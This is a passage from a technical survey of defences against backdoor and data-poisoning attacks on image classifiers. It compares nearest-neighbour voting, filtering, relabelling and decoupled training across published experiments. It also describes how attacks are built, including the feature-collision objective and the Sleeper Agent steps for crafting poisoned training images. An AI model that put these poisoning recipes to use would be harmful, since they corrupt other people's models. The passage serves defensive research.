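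When Huang and colleagues redrew their t-SNE plots using SimCLR features, the cluster of poisons disappeared, and the poisons lay close to images of their true class. In the clean-label attack, the true class is also the target class, so the neighbours' labels still match the poison's. The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because t-SNE distorts distances and nobody counted the neighbours' labels. They also show every poison for supervised training but only 30% of them for SimCLR, with 10% of the clean images in both cases, and this difference alone makes the SimCLR poisons look more scattered.

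In a better test from the same study, Huang and colleagues froze the SimCLR encoder and trained only the last part of the network on all the labels, including the poisoned ones, with no filtering or relabelling. The attack success rate was 5.2% for the small square and 9.5% for a warping trigger, compared with 100% and 98.6% after ordinary training. The inequality for features may explain the drop. If the trigger barely changes $h(x)$, the last layer would need enormous weights to turn that change into a lead of $2\tau$. Clean accuracy fell from about 94% to about 81%, so the frozen features were clearly worse for classification. But they only need to be good enough for the vote, because the defender can train the final model from scratch.

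### Changing only the space

The studies so far changed the encoder along with the rest of the method. Dey and Islam isolate the encoder's effect by computing the same neighbour disagreement score on the same poisoned labels in different feature spaces. Their label-only attack flips 3% of CIFAR-10's labels. They measure how well the score ranks poisoned examples for filtering, but do not test relabelling.

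Two of the spaces come from a ResNet-32, the same small network as the final model. One copy trained on the poisoned labels and the other on the clean ones. The other two come from DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels on images from the web. Dey and Islam use it frozen, meaning that they run it as published and train it no further, in a smaller version with 22 million parameters and a larger one with 87 million. With $k = 20$, the AUPRC of the same score was:

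| Feature space | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-32 trained on clean labels | 0.97 | 0.86 |

A random ranking would score about 0.03, so the poisoned model's features are almost useless on dog to cat. Their AUROC was also low, at 0.546, compared with 0.967 for the smaller DINOv2 and 0.995 for the network trained on clean labels.

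The network trained on clean labels serves only as a control, because a defender who had clean labels would not need to look for false ones. It uses the same architecture, images and number of features as the first row, and differs only in its training labels, so it rules out the possibility that ResNet-32 features are bad for this purpose. Its result is an unfairly high upper bound, because the network learned the true labels of the same images being inspected, and its features therefore nearly encode those labels.

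Dey and Islam's results show that the choice of score matters little in the poisoned model's features but a great deal in DINOv2's, which only partly supports their conclusion that the space matters far more than the score. In the poisoned model's features, none of the four scores they tried did well, with AUPRC between 0.22 and 0.27 on truck to deer and between 0.04 and 0.05 on dog to cat. One of the four compares an image with the average vector of each class, after dropping the fifth of the class furthest from a first estimate of that average. With the smaller DINOv2 encoder, it reached 0.98 on truck to deer and 0.73 on dog to cat. Switching to it from the neighbour score improved AUPRC slightly more than moving the neighbour score from the poisoned features to DINOv2 did, so a good space didn't make up for a coarse score.

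The neighbour score is coarse because it is based on a count of neighbours. With 20 neighbours it can take only 21 values, and on truck to deer 396 images share the maximum of 1. A filter deletes images from this end of the ranking, where those 396 are ordered only by their position in the dataset.

A defender who has already trained on the poisoned data could use the model's loss on each training example instead of its features, since false labels tend to be harder to fit. The loss detects poisons better than the neighbour vote in the same model, whose features retain hardly any trace of which labels were hard to fit, but it still performs poorly. On dog to cat it reached an AUPRC of 0.10, and a filter based on it would have to delete 29,393 clean images, more than half of the training set, to catch 90% of the poisons.

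Features learned without labels don't improve every defence. Activation clustering, an older method, splits each class into two groups by their features and treats one group as suspicious. It doesn't check whether a label suits an image, but relies on the kind of separation that Huang and colleagues saw in their pictures of supervised features. The training that hides poisons from the neighbour vote therefore makes them visible to activation clustering. Within the target class of the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam measured an AUROC of 0.903 for the method in the poisoned model's features and 0.122 in DINOv2's, where it mostly ranked poisons below clean cats.

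### What the encoder costs

Dey and Islam timed each step on the 50,000 training images. One training run of the ResNet-32 took 3,372 seconds. Passing every image through the smaller DINOv2 took 278 seconds and finding the neighbours took another 36, so the vote adds about 9% to the time of one training run. The larger version adds about 36%. The defender does this only once per dataset, even if the labels change, because the features don't depend on them. Scoring all the images then takes a hundredth of a second.

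Defences that search the features of a poisoned model have to train that model first, then train again on the data they keep, which doubles the training time. The timings come from one shared computing cluster, and Dey and Islam advise reading them as ratios. The ratios also depend on the final model, which here is the small ResNet-32. The encoder would add proportionally less to a longer training run on the same images.

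Training an encoder on the suspect data takes much more computation. Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR needs roughly four times as much as standard supervised training, and they reduced this by training for 100 passes over the data instead of 1,000. The choice of self-supervised method mattered little in their experiments. When they replaced SimCLR with either MoCo-V2 or BYOL, their full defence still kept the attack success rate below 2% against all four attacks. That defence removes the labels from suspicious examples and continues training on the images, so it neither filters nor relabels in the sense used here.

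Using a public encoder avoids most of this work, but someone else trained it, and attackers can plant backdoors in encoders too, as *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes.

### Unfamiliar images

The first limitation Dey and Islam name is that DINOv2 was trained on images much like CIFAR-10's. A k-NN classifier on its features reaches 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without further training of the encoder. The encoder never used the dataset's labels, but its features already separated the classes. The neighbourhoods might not form at all for medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection photographs, none of which Dey and Islam tested.

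Even among datasets of everyday photographs, how often an image's neighbours share its class varies a great deal. *MNN* (2023) lists the accuracy of a k-NN classifier with 200 neighbours, using features from an earlier self-supervised method, MSF, as 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 84.1% on STL-10, but 52.3% on CIFAR-100 and 35.3% on Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. If the training images behaved the same way, a defender who relabelled Tiny ImageNet by simple majority would replace nearly two thirds of the correct labels with wrong ones. A smaller k might do better, because 200 neighbours is a lot when each class has only 500 training images. But most of the literature on the vote uses CIFAR-10, a comparatively easy case.

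The vote works against a small patch because the encoder responds to an image's overall content and is insensitive to small local details. In a chest X-ray, such a detail may determine the correct label. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that frozen public encoders lose that detail. An X-ray with a small lesion could then lie among healthy ones, and relabelling would erase a correct diagnosis.

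Another medical study, *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026), tested a different way of finding wrong labels in frozen features. It trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2 and from BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder, and examined the loss on each example. The losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped by 53–61%, too much to separate the two groups reliably. The vote might still work on the same data, since a classifier's loss and a count of neighbours can disagree, as they did for Dey and Islam. But the result shows that using a well-known public encoder does not guarantee that false labels in medical data can be found. The paper also cites disagreement rates of 10–40% between experts in dermatology, so many neighbours there would have conflicting labels even without an attacker.

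When the domain is unfamiliar, the natural response is to train an encoder on the suspect images themselves. Gröger and colleagues do this without labels for X-rays, tissue samples and photographs of skin. When they planted altered copies in a set of X-rays and searched for them, ready-made features from ImageNet reached an AUROC of 0.797. An encoder trained on the X-rays with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached 0.985, but one trained with SimCLR reached only 0.761. DINO also did best on skin photographs, and SimCLR did worst. The choice of self-supervised method may therefore matter more outside CIFAR-10 than the results of Huang and colleagues suggest, although finding copies is easier than finding false labels.

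To find false labels, Gröger and colleagues compare just two distances for each image: $m_{=}$ to the nearest image with the same label, and $m_{\ne}$ to the nearest image with a different one. The score is

$$s = \frac{m_{\ne}^2}{m_{=}^2 + m_{\ne}^2}$$

and low values are suspicious. A truck labelled "deer" that lies 0.1 from the nearest correctly labelled truck and 0.4 from the nearest deer scores 0.06. If another poisoned truck with the same false label lies only 0.05 away, the score rises to 0.8 and the image looks clean. Gröger and colleagues planted their false labels at random, which makes such pairs uncommon. An attacker who sends every poison to one target class makes them much more likely.

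A defender with an unfamiliar dataset can at least count how often the neighbours' vote differs from the given label. If it differs for 40% of the examples, either the features or the labels are unfit for relabelling, because few attackers would corrupt that much data. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it can occur when the encoder separates the classes well, but also when the encoder has learned from the poisoned labels and placed each poisoned example near the class it is falsely labelled as.

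## Filtering and relabelling a poisoned training set

The 2018 rule either changes a label or leaves it in place, so a poison with an inconclusive vote stays in the training set as a poison. In 2022, Wang and colleagues closed this gap by adding deletion. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-18 encoder with SimCLR on all the training images, without their labels, for 1,000 passes over the data.
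2. For each image, take the k-NN vote in that feature space, with k set to half the number of images in a class. On CIFAR-10, k is 2,500.
3. Accept the image if its own label matches the vote, and reject it otherwise.
4. For each accepted image, compute the confidence of the vote, which is the fraction of neighbours that carry the winning label. Set the threshold T at the 80th percentile of these values, so that one accepted image in five exceeds it.
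5. Relabel each rejected image whose confidence exceeds T, using the label its neighbours voted for. Delete the other rejected images.
6. Train the final classifier, another ResNet-18, on the accepted and relabelled images.

Suppose T is 0.9. A poisoned image of a truck, labelled "deer", gets 94% of its neighbours' votes for "truck", so the method relabels it "truck" and keeps it. A second poisoned truck image gets only 70% for "truck", so the method deletes it. A third lies in an unusual part of the feature space where "deer" narrowly wins the vote, so the method accepts it with its false label.

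Apart from the encoder, this is close to Koplowitz and Brown's rule from 1981, which also relabels an example on a strong majority and discards it on a weak one. But Wang and colleagues keep any example whose own label gets the most votes, however narrowly, and they derive the threshold from the data. A fixed threshold would be a guess, because the share of votes that a typical clean image gets depends on the encoder and on k. Relabelling a fixed number of images would also involve a guess, because the defender doesn't know how many are poisoned. Wang and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to T, but they report them only for the 80th percentile.

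They also use a k of 2,500, while most other studies use 10 or 20. They found that this filtered more accurately than smaller values, but each of the eight hairless cats from the earlier example could get at most seven of its 2,500 votes from the others.

The second version of the method replaces the vote with what Wang and colleagues call an energy score, which uses every training image and gives closer ones more weight. If $I_c$ is the set of other images labelled $c$, the score of image $i$ for that class is

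$$S_c(i) = \log\left(\frac{1}{\# I_c}\sum_{j \in I_c} \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\theta)}{\sum_{m \ne i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_m/\theta)}\right)$$

The class with the highest energy score replaces the winning label, and the score itself replaces the vote's confidence. At a temperature $\theta$ of 0.5, an image with similarity 0.9 counts about five times as much as one with similarity 0.1. Because the score is an average, a class does not score higher just by having more images, whereas in a plain vote the poisons add to the target class's count. In practice the two versions filter almost equally well. With 1,000 poisons, the energy score accepts 89.1% of the clean images and 2.9% of the poisons, compared with 89.0% and 3.2% for the vote.

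### The last 32 poisons

Wang and colleagues tested which steps of the k-NN version matter by leaving some out. They used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images and a BadNets-style trigger, a 3×3 patch of random noise.

| Steps | Clean images accepted | Poisons accepted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 94.19% |
| Filtering only | 88.95% | 3.2% | 68.9% | 91.94% |
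| Relabelling only | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 94.06% |
| Filtering and relabelling | 88.95% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 92.37% |
| Both, with an autoencoder instead of SimCLR | 22.31% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 51.15% |

Filtering removes 968 of the 1,000 poisons, which is good by the usual standards of detection, but it fails as a defence. The 32 poisons it misses make up fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining images and still give the attacker a success rate of 68.9%.

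Relabelling alone does even worse, at 79.8%, but filtering and relabelling together bring the rate down to 4.2%. Wang and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work, which found that a model can unlearn a backdoor if it trains on triggered images with their true labels. A truck image with the trigger and the label "truck" is a counterexample to the rule that the trigger means "deer".

The linear classifier from the first section shows how a counterexample works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two trucks with the same trigger $\delta$. The first has slipped through the filter with the label "deer", and the second has its true label back. To fit both with a margin of $\tau$, the model needs

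$$(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot (x_1 + \delta) \ge \tau$$

$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{deer}}) \cdot (x_2 + \delta) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two lines gives

$$(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot (x_1 - x_2) \ge 2\tau$$

The model can no longer fit the poison by giving the trigger more weight, because that would push the second truck towards "deer" by the same amount. It has to use some other difference between the two trucks, which amounts to memorising $x_1$ and doesn't help the attacker with new trucks.

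Wang and colleagues don't report how many poisons they relabelled, but the threshold T allows a rough estimate. If the patch doesn't affect the encoder's output, the votes around poisoned images should be about as decisive as those around accepted ones. About a fifth of the 968 rejected poisons, or 190, would then exceed T. With both steps, those 190 triggered images carry their true labels and 32 carry the target label. With relabelling only, about 810 poisons keep the false label, because their votes fell short of T and the method did not delete them. On this estimate, most triggered images have the false label under relabelling alone, but only a small minority do under the full method, which fits the two attack success rates.

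The comparison between the second and fourth rows is the best evidence for the explanation. Both runs accept the same proportions of clean images and poisons, so the relabelled images must account for nearly all of the fall from 68.9% to 4.2%. The relabelled images include both poisons and clean images, and Wang and colleagues did not test the two groups separately. But clean images don't contain the trigger, so they seem unlikely to have weakened the backdoor this much.

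The autoencoder run had an attack success rate of only 3.7%, which is harder to explain. Its vote agreed with only 22% of the clean labels, so most of the labels it gave to rejected poisons were probably wrong. It also left 53 poisons among about 10,900 accepted clean images, a concentration more than six times as high as with SimCLR.

One possible reason is that a counterexample does not need a correct label. A triggered truck labelled "horse" is bad training data, but it still contradicts the rule that the trigger means "deer". Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue offer some support in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*. They also relabel suspicious images, and their label predictor was right only 39–47% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, yet the attack success rate fell to about 1% or less for all three triggers they tried there.

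The other possible reason is that the classifier was too poor to learn the backdoor. It classified only 51% of clean images correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 5% of images would go to the target class by accident. Only 3.7% went there, so this model shows no sign of a backdoor, but it may have had too little usable data to learn much of anything. Wang and colleagues did not include a run with only the autoencoder and filtering, which would help to separate the two explanations.

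### Other triggers and other defences

Wang and colleagues tested three more triggers on CIFAR-10. They used a faint chessboard that changes every other pixel by 3 steps out of 255, a noise patch blended into the image at 40% opacity, and WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly. They used 5,000 poisons for WaNet and 1,000 for each of the others. WaNet starts from a lower attack success rate than in its original study, where the attacker also controlled the training run.

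Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in per cent:

| Trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Decoupled training | k-NN vote | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.9 / 94.14 | 100 / 92.75 | 97.4 / 91.14 | 0.7 / 92.57 | 2.6 / 91.46 | 2.8 / 91.91 |
| Patch | 98.4 / 94.19 | 3.2 / 94.49 | 3.2 / 94.49 | 1.5 / 91.49 | 4.2 / 92.37 | 4.9 / 92.12 |
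| Blended patch | 99.9 / 94.14 | 1.7 / 94.50 | 49.9 / 94.36 | 1.4 / 91.89 | 4.2 / 92.13 | 2.5 / 92.10 |
| WaNet | 67.6 / 93.11 | 68.9 / 87.05 | 63.5 / 93.04 | 0.7 / 91.65 | 3.6 / 92.24 | 1.3 / 91.25 |

Spectral signatures, like activation clustering, filters images using the poisoned model's features, but it looks for unusually large activations. Wang and colleagues gave both filters the target class, and gave spectral signatures the number of poisons, information a real defender lacks. With this help, activation clustering beat the vote on the two small patches without reducing clean accuracy, but it was useless against the chessboard and WaNet. Wang and colleagues suggest that an image with a small patch keeps most of the features of its source class, which sets it apart from clean images of the target class. When the trigger covers the whole image, the poisoned model can place the poisons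 among those clean images in feature space.

(The two older methods have identical figures for the patch, down to the second decimal of clean accuracy. That may be a coincidence, or it may be a slip in the table.)

The k-NN vote's main advantage over the older filters is that it works about equally well against all four triggers. Decoupled training, the method of Huang and colleagues, has a lower attack success rate than the vote against every trigger. A classifier with 92% accuracy whose mistakes were spread evenly would misclassify about 1% of images as the target class even without a backdoor. Decoupled training is close to that rate, but the vote's 2.6–4.2% is somewhat above it, so a trace of the backdoor may survive the vote.

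Requiring the vote and the energy score to agree did not consistently reduce attack success, and it lowered clean accuracy with every trigger. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two checks accept mostly the same images.

On the MNIST digits, the vote reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% or less for the chessboard and the blended patch, but left 9.3% for the ordinary patch. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. The MNIST tests did not include WaNet because it hardly changes a white digit on a black background.

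The defence also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the k-NN version reduced accuracy from 94.45% to 91.71%, increasing errors by about half. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking first whether a dataset contains poisons, and cleaning it only if it does. The 91.71% is lower than the 92.37% that the same method reached with 1,000 poisons in the data. Poisoning is unlikely to have helped, so the gap gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary from run to run, and differences of half a point between two defences mean little.

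Wang and colleagues also raised the number of poisons and found the method still effective when 10% of the training set was poisoned. This is a less severe test of the vote than it may seem, because they drew the poisons from classes other than the target. If they spread 5,000 poisons evenly over nine classes, only 11% of the images in each would be poisons, compared with 20% when an attacker mislabels 1,000 trucks. None of these attackers designed the trigger to evade the defence, and the attack success rate is higher when attackers do.

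### Deleting a suspect

Every method in the table needs a way to handle suspicious images, many of which are clean. In the experiment with 1,000 patches, the vote rejected 968 poisons but also about 5,400 clean images, so roughly 85% of the rejected images were clean. Later methods still have this problem. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a model to learn the backdoor and forget the clean images, so that its errors can be used to separate the two. After about ten rounds the separation is decent, but the losses of some clean images still overlap with those of poisons.

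The simplest treatment is to delete suspected examples, but the defender loses a good example whenever the suspicion is wrong. Judging by the filtering run above, losing 11% of the clean data lowers accuracy by about two points. A filter based on neighbours removes the images that look least like the rest of their class, so the lost images are not a random sample. A stronger filter can delete more. Dey and Islam ran SPECTRE, a refined version of spectral signatures, against a label-only attack that turns trucks into deer. SPECTRE stopped the attack but deleted 20% of every class. Filtering with a simpler score in DINOv2's feature space deleted 6% of the data and gave higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate.

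Deletion also does nothing about the poisons it misses. The 32 poisons the filter missed in the filtering run had no counterexamples, because it had removed every other image with the trigger. This matters less if the filter catches nearly every poison, as *Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) shows. The paper compared its own defence, which relabels, with spectral-signature filtering for nine pairs of source and target class on CIFAR-10, using a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The attack success rate averaged 2.5% with its defence and 2.0% with filtering. The filter was given the target class and the share of poisons, so it could remove about the right number of images. Without that information, a defender has to choose between missing poisons and deleting more clean data, and beyond some point more deletion stops helping.

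### Relabelling a suspect

Chan and Ong's method finds poisoned images from gradients rather than neighbours. It trains a model on the poisoned data, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each image's pixels. In the target class, the strongest pattern shared by these gradients resembles the trigger. The method flags images whose gradients match the pattern as suspected poisons, estimates which class they came from, and gives them that label. It then adds the pattern to images from the other classes, keeps their labels, and retrains the model on the result for one pass.

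Adding the pattern to clean images produces far more counterexamples than relabelling alone, because the defender can make them from any clean image. The defence worked in all 18 experiments, nine with the single pixel and nine with an unrelated picture overlaid at 20% opacity. The model classified at most 16.6% of triggered images correctly before the defence and 81–98% afterwards, while clean accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point. Chan and Ong did not test relabelling without the added pattern, so their results support the counterexample explanation in general but don't show how much the relabelled poisons contributed. Their method also relies on the attack having a single source class, since it gives every suspect the same new label.

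Relabelling a clean image that was wrongly flagged as poisoned can do more harm than deleting it. In Wang and colleagues' method it always does, because the same vote flags the image and chooses its new label. The vote flags a correctly labelled image of a cat only when its neighbours favour another class, so any new label it receives is false. The threshold limits the damage, since clean images with misleading neighbours seldom get a near-unanimous vote. In the run with relabelling only, clean accuracy fell by just 0.13 points.

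Liu and colleagues flag suspicious images and relabel them in separate steps. An existing detector first flags a fixed share of the training set, normally 5%. In one version, the method then finds the nearest class centre to each flagged image in a self-supervised feature space. If that class matches the image's label, the method changes nothing, so a clean image flagged by mistake is unaffected as long as the second step identifies its class correctly. Otherwise, the method changes the label and stamps a black 2×2 square in the corner of the image.

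The stamp is a second trigger, controlled by the defender. The model trains on the whole set and learns both that the attacker's trigger means "deer" and that the stamp cancels it. At test time the defender stamps every input, so the attacker's backdoor no longer works, although it is still in the model.

In the run by Wang and colleagues, relabelled and unrelabelled poisons looked alike but had conflicting labels, and the model learned the labels of the larger group. The stamp removes this conflict, so relabelling can work without deletion even if the defender doesn't find most of the poisons. When 10% of the training set carried a patch and the detector flagged 5%, at least half of the poisons kept their false labels, yet the attack success rate was 1.2%. When the detector flagged only 1%, the success rate was 62%.

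Flagging too many examples lowers clean accuracy. With 1% of the data poisoned, raising the flagged share from 1% to 10% reduced clean accuracy from 94.45% to 91.23%, because at least nine in ten of the flagged examples were then clean. Liu and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the detector and of the new labels separately. Clean accuracy stayed high if either was accurate, while attack success depended more on the detector.

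The poisoned model's top prediction for a poison is the attacker's label, so the new labels have to come from elsewhere. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, tried using the rest of the model's output. Their model classified poisoned images as the target class, but the true class was among its top two predictions for over 80% of BadNets poisons. They therefore removed the assigned class from the output and trained a second model on the remaining classes' probabilities.

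The idea is sensible, but it left attack success rates high. Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the rate fell only from 97.9% to 91.2%. Over six attacks, the average fell from 94.4% to 78.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Huo and Wolter reduced the average to 3.3% by adding a stage in which the two models learn from each other on a small set of clean images. In most of the studies here, the defender has no such set.

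### Keeping the image without its label

A defender who distrusts a label but doesn't know the right one can discard the label and keep the image. Huang and colleagues do this in decoupled training. They start from the frozen SimCLR encoder described earlier and train the last layers on all the labels, using a loss that widens the gap between well-fitted and badly fitted examples. They then remove the labels from the half of the training set with the highest loss. Finally, they tune the whole network on both halves by semi-supervised learning, in which the model's own predictions replace the missing labels.

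Removing the labels from suspected images works even when many of them are clean. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 2,500 images are poisons but 25,000 lose their labels, so at least 90% of the unlabelled images are clean. Even so, clean accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.4% for a BadNets patch, and the attack success rate was 1.0%. The network can still learn what trucks look like from a clean, unlabelled image of one, and it can usually infer the missing label.

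Huang and colleagues also tested a variant closer to deletion, in which they kept the encoder frozen and tuned the last layers on the trusted half alone. Clean accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 82.3% when the last layers had trained on everything. The full method reached 92.4%, but its lead over the variant overstates the benefit of keeping unlabelled images, because the full method also tunes the whole network.

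If the model has already learned the trigger, it will guess "deer" for an unlabelled truck that carries it, which restores the poisoned label. When Huang and colleagues replaced the SimCLR encoder with one trained on the poisoned labels and left the other stages unchanged, the attack success rate was 100%.

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this danger in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*. In self-training, a model labels images and then trains on the labels it is most confident about, over several rounds. They trained a first model on a fifth of CIFAR-10, with a trigger in 10% of those images, and treated the other four fifths as unlabelled. From then on, they used only the model's own labels, not the attacker's.

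Self-training on only clean unlabelled images removed the backdoor, reducing the attack success rate to 0.8%. The rate stayed at 100% when 10% of the unlabelled images carried the trigger, and when the clean unlabelled images were combined with the original poisoned ones. Discarding every label in the dataset therefore did not remove the backdoor, because the model restored the false labels.

Pal and colleagues then tried to hide the trigger from the model during labelling by cropping each original image to a random half and turning it upside down. Attack success fell to 2–5% when 1% of the unlabelled images contained the trigger, but was still 51–75% when 10% did. At the 1% rate, clean accuracy was also seven to nine points lower than with ordinary self-training.

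Pal and colleagues' other remedy resembles a neighbour vote. They sorted the images into ten clusters in a SimCLR feature space and gave each cluster the most common label in it. Those labels replaced the poisoned model's guesses in the first round. The attack success rate was 0.9%, even with the trigger in 10% of the images. But every image received its cluster's label, whether or not its original label was suspicious, and clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.0%. They call these results preliminary, and they tested only one trigger.

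The same feedback may explain a disagreement about decoupled training. Huang and colleagues report that it prevents backdoors even when 20% of the data is poisoned. Wang and colleagues found that as the number of poisons increased, the chessboard trigger's success rate against it rose to nearly 100%, while their own method remained effective. They attribute the failure to repeated filtering. Once a few poisons pass as clean, the model relearns the trigger and more poisons pass in the next round. Their own method filters only once. Huang and colleagues also describe a single split, so this explanation may apply only to the version that Wang and colleagues ran.

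Liu and colleagues also found failures, but traced them to the encoder. When the attack's trigger differed from image to image, the poisons formed a cluster even after self-supervised learning, and decoupled training failed. That would be a problem for any defence, including the k-NN vote, that expects poisons to lie among clean images of their true class.

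## Clean-label and label-only backdoors

In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, every poison had both a trigger in the image and a false label. The nearest-neighbour vote is meant to find the false label. Clean-label attacks omit the false label and label-only attacks omit the trigger, which changes what the vote can find and how relabelling affects the poisons, even if the attacker doesn't know about the vote.

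### Frogs with the features of an airplane

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker takes some photographs of frogs and changes each one slightly, until an encoder gives it almost the same vector as the airplane. Let $x_b$ be a frog, $x_t$ the airplane and $\phi$ the encoder. The poison is

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

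The first term moves the image's features towards the airplane's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, so a person still labels the result "frog". When the victim trains on these images, the class boundary shifts to put them on the frog side, and the airplane, whose features are close to theirs, ends up on that side too.

This attack has no trigger and affects only one image, so it is not a backdoor. But it was used in the best-known test of the k-NN vote on clean-label poisons, *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* by Peri, Gupta and colleagues. Their filter, Deep k-NN, finds each example's nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance in the network's last hidden layer, and deletes the example unless its label is the most common among them. A poisoned frog lies among airplanes in that layer, so the filter deletes it.

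Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against the feature collision and convex polytope attacks. Each feature collision attack used 50 poisons, and each convex polytope attack used five, which surround the airplane in feature space. They counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence. The table compares Deep k-NN with a simpler filter that deletes the images furthest from the average of their class.

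| Attack | Filter | Poisons deleted | Clean images deleted | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class average | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

In the convex polytope tests, the victim had only 500 images for fine-tuning, so 4.3% is about 21 clean images for every five poisons. The model still reached 93.9% accuracy.

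These detection rates are excellent, but the network that supplied the features had finished training on clean images before any poison was added. This helps explain why Deep k-NN looks much worse in Dey and Islam's experiments, where the network had trained on the poisoned labels.

A second problem is that the vote works against a feature-collision poison only when the encoder is sensitive to the attacker's changes to the image, whereas it works against a stamped truck when the encoder ignores such changes. If a poisoned frog's features stay close to those of other frogs, the vote is still "frog". A defender who finds neighbours with one encoder and trains a different network might therefore miss poisons that collide only in the second. Convex polytope poisons do carry over between networks to some extent, since two of the eight networks in these tests were not used to craft them. But all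 eight were conventional classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and a public encoder such as DINOv2 is less similar to the networks used for crafting.

### How many neighbours Deep k-NN needs

The simplest way for a poisoned frog to survive the defence is to have other poisoned frogs as neighbours. If there are $n$ poisons and $k$ is more than $2n$, the poisons can't form a majority of the $k$ neighbours. Peri and colleagues found that the defence began to reach its best results at about this point, with k = 10 against five poisons. They looked for a rule based on class size instead, because a defender doesn't know $n$.

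The best compromise between missed poisons and lost clean images came with k between one and two times the number of images in a class. Accuracy fell slightly when k exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times. The upper limit arises because each image in a class of $N$ has at most $N-1$ others to vote for its label, while a neighbouring class can supply $N$ votes against it. Once k is large enough to include both classes completely, an ordinary image loses the vote.

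On the full CIFAR-10 training set, this rule would give a k between 5,000 and 10,000. Wang and colleagues used 2,500, and Dey and Islam used 20.

The rule also assumes that the attacked image's true class is well represented. (This report calls it the source class, but Peri and colleagues call it the target class.) Without the copying of rare examples described earlier, the defence's success rate fell when that class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger attack of the same family, tested a more extreme case, in which the attacker wanted the model to classify photographs of flowers, a class that CIFAR-10 doesn't have, as ships. With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, although the same k completely stopped it for an image from one of CIFAR-10's own classes. Stopping it for the flowers required a k above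 150, which deleted more than 70 images from the fine-tuning set, 45 of them clean.

### When the original label was right

Deep k-NN deletes the poisoned frog image. Relabelling it would change "frog" to "airplane", even though the picture shows a frog. The vote correctly flags the example as faulty, but changing the label can't fix it because the fault is in the pixels.

How much this matters depends on how the victim trains. If the victim keeps the encoder frozen and trains only the last layer, the new label suits the features. The poison becomes another point labelled "airplane" near the attacked airplane image, which probably protects that image. If the victim trains a whole network from scratch, the network has to learn that certain frogs are airplanes, and the attacker's faint alterations distinguish those frogs from all the others. A model learns a backdoor trigger from stamped trucks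 in the same way. Fifty such images may be too few to do any harm, but the size of the risk is unknown because Peri and colleagues tested only deletion. Deleting a poisoned image avoids the risk and loses only one photograph of a frog.

### Backdoor images that stay in their own class

In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues put clean-label and feature-collision attacks in a single category. The two can be very different for a nearest-neighbour vote, because a clean-label backdoor doesn't require the poisoned examples to leave their class. For example, the attacker can use photographs of deer labelled "deer".

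Simply stamping the trigger on ordinary deer is a weak attack, and the linear classifier from the first section shows why. Let $m = (w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot x$ be the lead that the image gives "deer" without the trigger. To fit the poison with margin $\tau$, training needs

$$(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot \delta \ge \tau - m$$

For a mislabelled truck, $m$ is $-\tau$ or less, so the trigger must contribute at least $2\tau$. For an easy photograph of a deer, $m$ is already $\tau$ or more, so the model can fit the image without learning the trigger. If the deer is hard to recognise, $m$ is close to zero and the trigger must contribute about $\tau$.

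In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) use adversarial perturbations or generative models to make images harder to classify while keeping them plausible for their label. The model then relies on the trigger, which is easier to learn.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, keep even the trigger out of the training data. To turn trucks into deer, say, their attacker would proceed as follows:

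1. Train a stand-in for the victim's network on clean data.
2. Pick the photographs of deer that would have the largest effect on training, measured by the size of their gradients.
3. Adjust the pixels of those photographs, by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that training on them pushes the network in the same direction as training on triggered trucks labelled "deer" would.
4. Retrain the stand-in on the altered data from time to time, and continue adjusting.

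If $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the gradient from the altered deer with their true labels, and $g_{\text{attack}}$ is the gradient from triggered trucks with the label "deer", step 3 minimises

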